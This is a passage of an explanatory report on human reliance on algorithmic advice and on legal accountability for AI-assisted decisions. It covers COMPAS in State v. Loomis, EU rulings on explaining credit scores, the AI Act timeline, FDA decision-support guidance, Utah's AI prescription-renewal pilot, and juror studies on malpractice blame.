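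Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people generally relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person, in tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photo. This is compatible with the previous finding, because these participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

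Doctors can also keep trusting an algorithm for too long. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians saw an AI system's classifications of patients and how the patients fared with or without treatment. The physicians struggled to learn from results that contradicted the system. The researchers didn't say whether the system had been validated, and they think the physicians probably assumed it had. In practice, doctors would have more information about each patient, which might make the system's errors easier to spot.

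### What the public wants from courts and hospitals

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Americans to read about a judge making a bail or sentencing decision. The researchers randomly varied how much the judge relied on AI:

| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Fairness of the process (1 to 5) | Positive minus negative words chosen |
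|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI only | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The differences in the first two columns are small, perhaps because those scales were mostly about judges in general. When participants picked words to describe the judge they had read about, full reliance on AI hurt the judge's image much more than using AI alongside expertise did.

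In a study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings overall than White and Hispanic participants, but the effect of AI on the ratings didn't differ significantly by race. The ratings therefore don't support their suggestion that Black participants may be more open to AI-assisted decisions. People who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants than White ones. But a judge's confidence isn't good evidence that a tool works, so trust based on it may not be warranted.

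The public may prefer human judges partly because of a mistake. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

People also seem to want different things from courts and hospitals. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total, spent several days weighing accuracy against explanation. They generally preferred the more accurate system for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but considered explanations at least as important for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. This roughly matches the argument that imposed decisions need reasons more than medical advice does, although patients can't overrule a kidney-matching system either.

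### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

A useful explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. If it makes them accept both more often, it increases their trust without making that trust more justified.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes one study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in some of the studies it covers, clinicians relied too much on AI or showed related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), concludes that the most consistent factors were whether the advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI.

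In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized experiment that directly tested the effect of bad advice. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the advice came from an ordinary model and some from models they had deliberately biased, for instance to suggest pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without advice, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

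| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. That should have been a warning, but the heat maps didn't significantly reduce the harm.

Even a fully readable model may not help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see how a simple model estimated apartment prices were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A defendant's lawyer has more time and a stronger motive to look for errors than a busy judge does, so a readable score could still be valuable in court even if it doesn't make the judge more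 careful.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends giving clinicians information about a system's purpose, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence, so they can decide whether to rely on it, check it or reject it.

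## Who answers for the decision in law

A clinician who knows a system's limits and relies on it anyway may have to defend that choice if the patient is harmed. In practice, legal accountability requires a person who must give reasons for the decision, a way for others to contest those reasons, and someone who pays if the decision wrongly causes harm.

An opaque model makes each of these harder. A judge can report a risk score but can't explain it, and a defendant can't dispute an error he can't find. Payment becomes harder to win as models improve. A patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove negligence, meaning the doctor did something a reasonable doctor would not have done. If a model makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, following it looks reasonable. A patient harmed by one of its remaining mistakes may then be unable to show that anyone was at fault.

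### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and to driving a car without its owner's permission. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, and the judge cited them when he imposed a six-year sentence. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal the details of its algorithm, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel.

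Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion, two of his main objections were that the secrecy kept him from challenging the score's scientific validity and that the score took his gender into account.

The court ruled against him, even though neither he nor the sentencing judge knew how the company had calculated the score. It reasoned that he could check the answers on his questionnaire and dispute any that were wrong. Checking them would not help a defendant whose answers were correct but given too much weight. The court also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would be less accurate.

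The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports must also warn judges, among other things, that COMPAS's method is secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk.

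The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis* (2017) argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges more skeptical, partly because they don't indicate how serious the problems are. A judge who learns that a score may be too high for Black defendants still doesn't know whether to lower it by one point or four. The requirement to give independent reasons is also weak if judges make up those reasons after deciding.

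Other US courts and legislatures have given defendants more access to their risk assessments. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a sentencing court violated a man's right to due process by letting him see only a summary of his assessment. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial tools opens the data behind them to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculation of their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to block such requests. These rules would fully reveal how a secret points table produces a score, but they would help much less with boosted trees.

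None of this compensates anyone. US judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and suing a tool's developer may not work either. A New Jersey court released a man after considering the Public Safety Assessment, and days later he allegedly shot someone dead. The victim's mother sued the foundation that developed the assessment. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the assessment was not a "product" under New Jersey's liability law.

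### The European right to an explanation

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a clerk turn down everyone with a low score.

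An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable them to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court suggested that a company might meet that standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It ruled that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people couldn't follow it.

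A company can explain a decision even if its model is opaque. Suppose an applicant scores 48 and needs 50. The company changes one fact at a time, reruns the model, and finds that he would have scored 53 without a late payment in March. He can check whether the payment was late, but he doesn't learn whether late payments deserve so much weight. He might also have passed if he had lived longer at his address, and then the company could choose which explanation to give him.

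The court also treated secrecy differently from the court in *Loomis*. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers the information a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Someone independent can therefore examine the method even if the customer can't.

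A European defendant couldn't rely directly on this ruling at a bail hearing, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice. That directive also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access doesn't mention the logic behind them.

### What the AI Act requires so far

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, fills part of this gap. A person who believes that a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly harms their health, safety or rights can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so the right remains when a human approves the result. A prisoner scored by a tool like Catalonia's RisCanvi could probably use it.

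It is less clear whether he could use it today. In July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, these delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 didn't change. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the later date for systems built into products. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

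| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | February 2, 2025 |
| Most of the rest of the Act, including a duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those in law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for systems in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

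White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* places the postponed duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But Chapter III also defines high-risk systems, so a court might decide that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. The delay also covers the duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and notice when they are relying too much on the system.

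### Medical advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from that category. One condition, as the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes it, is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations and so doesn't rely primarily on them. Another is that the software doesn't analyze medical images or signals. The network that reads ECGs and the mammography software are therefore devices, regardless of how much doctors can find out about them.

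The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, to replace one from January 6. Frier Levitt, another law firm, lists what the agency recommends that developers disclose:

- what the software is for and which patients it covers
- what information it needs
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language

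These facts help a doctor judge whether the software has a good record with similar patients, but they don't show why it gave this patient this score. The FDA's test therefore seems to require much less than an explanation of each recommendation, though it's unclear how strictly the agency would apply the test to an opaque model. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't address AI.

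Before the 2026 version, developers who wanted to avoid regulation could offer only a list of options. The FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The agency also made urgency part of the test of whether a doctor can independently review a recommendation, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry may not have time to check its basis. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are urgent. The hourly choice about vasopressin in septic shock might or might not count.

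Software that fails the test is legal but counts as a device, so the FDA can require the company to show that it is safe and effective. In principle, then, either the doctor or the agency should be able to check the software.

### Prescriptions renewed by software in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The system can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pilot originally covered 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants.

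The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its name, the parties signed in October 2025. Human review becomes lighter in stages:

| Stage | Physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
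| Later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later tightened the first stage by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

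In a letter on April 20, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has kept expanding the program. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) describes three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

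Utah can waive state rules but not federal ones. The federal exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check doesn't seem to apply once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, because the software is then no longer advising a clinician. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

If a renewal harms someone, the state points to the physician named on every prescription. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls this person "an accountable practitioner behind every order". It also says that patients keep all their usual legal remedies and that companies must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

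In the signed agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. This is fair to the physician, who may never have seen the case, but it makes the physician less accountable, which removes one of the main reasons for wanting a licensed person's name on the prescription. According to its slides, *Healthcare AI*, the state has since told the medical board that it updated the terms to clarify liability.

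The patient can still sue. The agreement protects Doctronic and its physicians only from certain state enforcement, and Doctronic must cover the state's losses. A claim against the physician might fail if a court decided that letting the system use the physician's name wasn't negligent. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello notes that it is unclear whether the company would have a signing doctor's usual responsibility. Courts haven't decided, mostly because no one has brought them the question. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that also found unresolved questions about accountability.

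### Blame for following advice and for ignoring it

Most doctors will face this problem when they use a model's advice. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of 1,000 patients and a model is right about 90%. They disagree about 200 patients, and the model is right about 150 of them. If the doctor always follows the model, she makes 50 mistakes that she would have avoided alone and avoids 150 that she would have made. Always following the model is clearly better than never following it, but each of those 50 patients can argue that the doctor's own judgment was correct and that she abandoned it for a computer's.

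Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with accepted practice, so legal scholars thought that doctors were safest rejecting unusual advice. *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes an experiment that tested this with 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give a standard or nonstandard drug dose, and in every version the patient was harmed.

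In a study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, participants judged physicians more favorably for accepting standard AI advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave physicians no similar protection, even though it meant giving the standard dose. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer calls the older theory reasonable but concludes that people "seem to trust AI more than" the theory assumed.

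Radiologists seem to face more risk when they ignore AI. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study led by Brown University researchers in which people considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) adds that participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

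That information matters because a correct alert looks much more convincing after a patient has been harmed. If nine out of ten alerts are false alarms, a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of them. A juror who hears about only one patient sees a computer that found the bleeding and a doctor who overruled it. Radiologists who expect this may order a follow-up scan after every alert, which would bring back the overtesting that better predictions were supposed to reduce.

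How a hospital uses the software can also affect blame. In a follow-up study in *Nature Health*, mock jurors considered a patient with a suspected stroke whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, with the AI's help, rather than once, even though the injury was the same. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that liability risk could discourage investment in the technology. A second reading takes time, though, so a hospital that adopts it for legal protection may lose much of the labor saving that made the software attractive.

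These studies measure reactions to short hypothetical cases. In a real trial, jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are better evidence of what doctors have to worry about than of how often they would lose.

### What a human signature adds

Wisconsin requires judges to give their own reasons, and Utah requires a physician's name. These requirements can create accountability. A judge who has to defend a sentence in public may examine the score more carefully, and a doctor who could lose a license may refuse to sign a dangerous prescription. An injured person can also question whoever signed.

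The person who signs for a decision must be able to find mistakes and have the authority to stop them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The final stage of Utah's pilot comes close to this. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous, a physician's name will be on all 10. But physicians who review a random 10% of renewals will see about one of the dangerous ones, after the patient already has the drug.

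Agreement rates don't show whether human review is working, either. Another company in Utah's program, Legion Health, must reach more than 98% agreement with clinicians before they stop reviewing its renewals in advance. If clinicians would refuse only 1 request in 100, software that approved everything would agree with them 99% of the time. Clinicians who approved renewals without reading them would raise the figure further and end advance review sooner. A better test would include some requests that a physician ought to refuse and count how many the reviewers catch. Utah's newer pilots for starting treatment are stricter. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first, and the system must not miss any of the conditions that should make it stop.

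Holding the company liable would do more to prevent repeated mistakes than disciplining the physician whose name is on the prescription, because the company can fix a fault for every patient at once, while even a careful reviewer can correct only the cases they see. Utah has kept company liability possible by preserving patients' right to sue and requiring insurance, but a patient would still have to persuade a court that the company is responsible.
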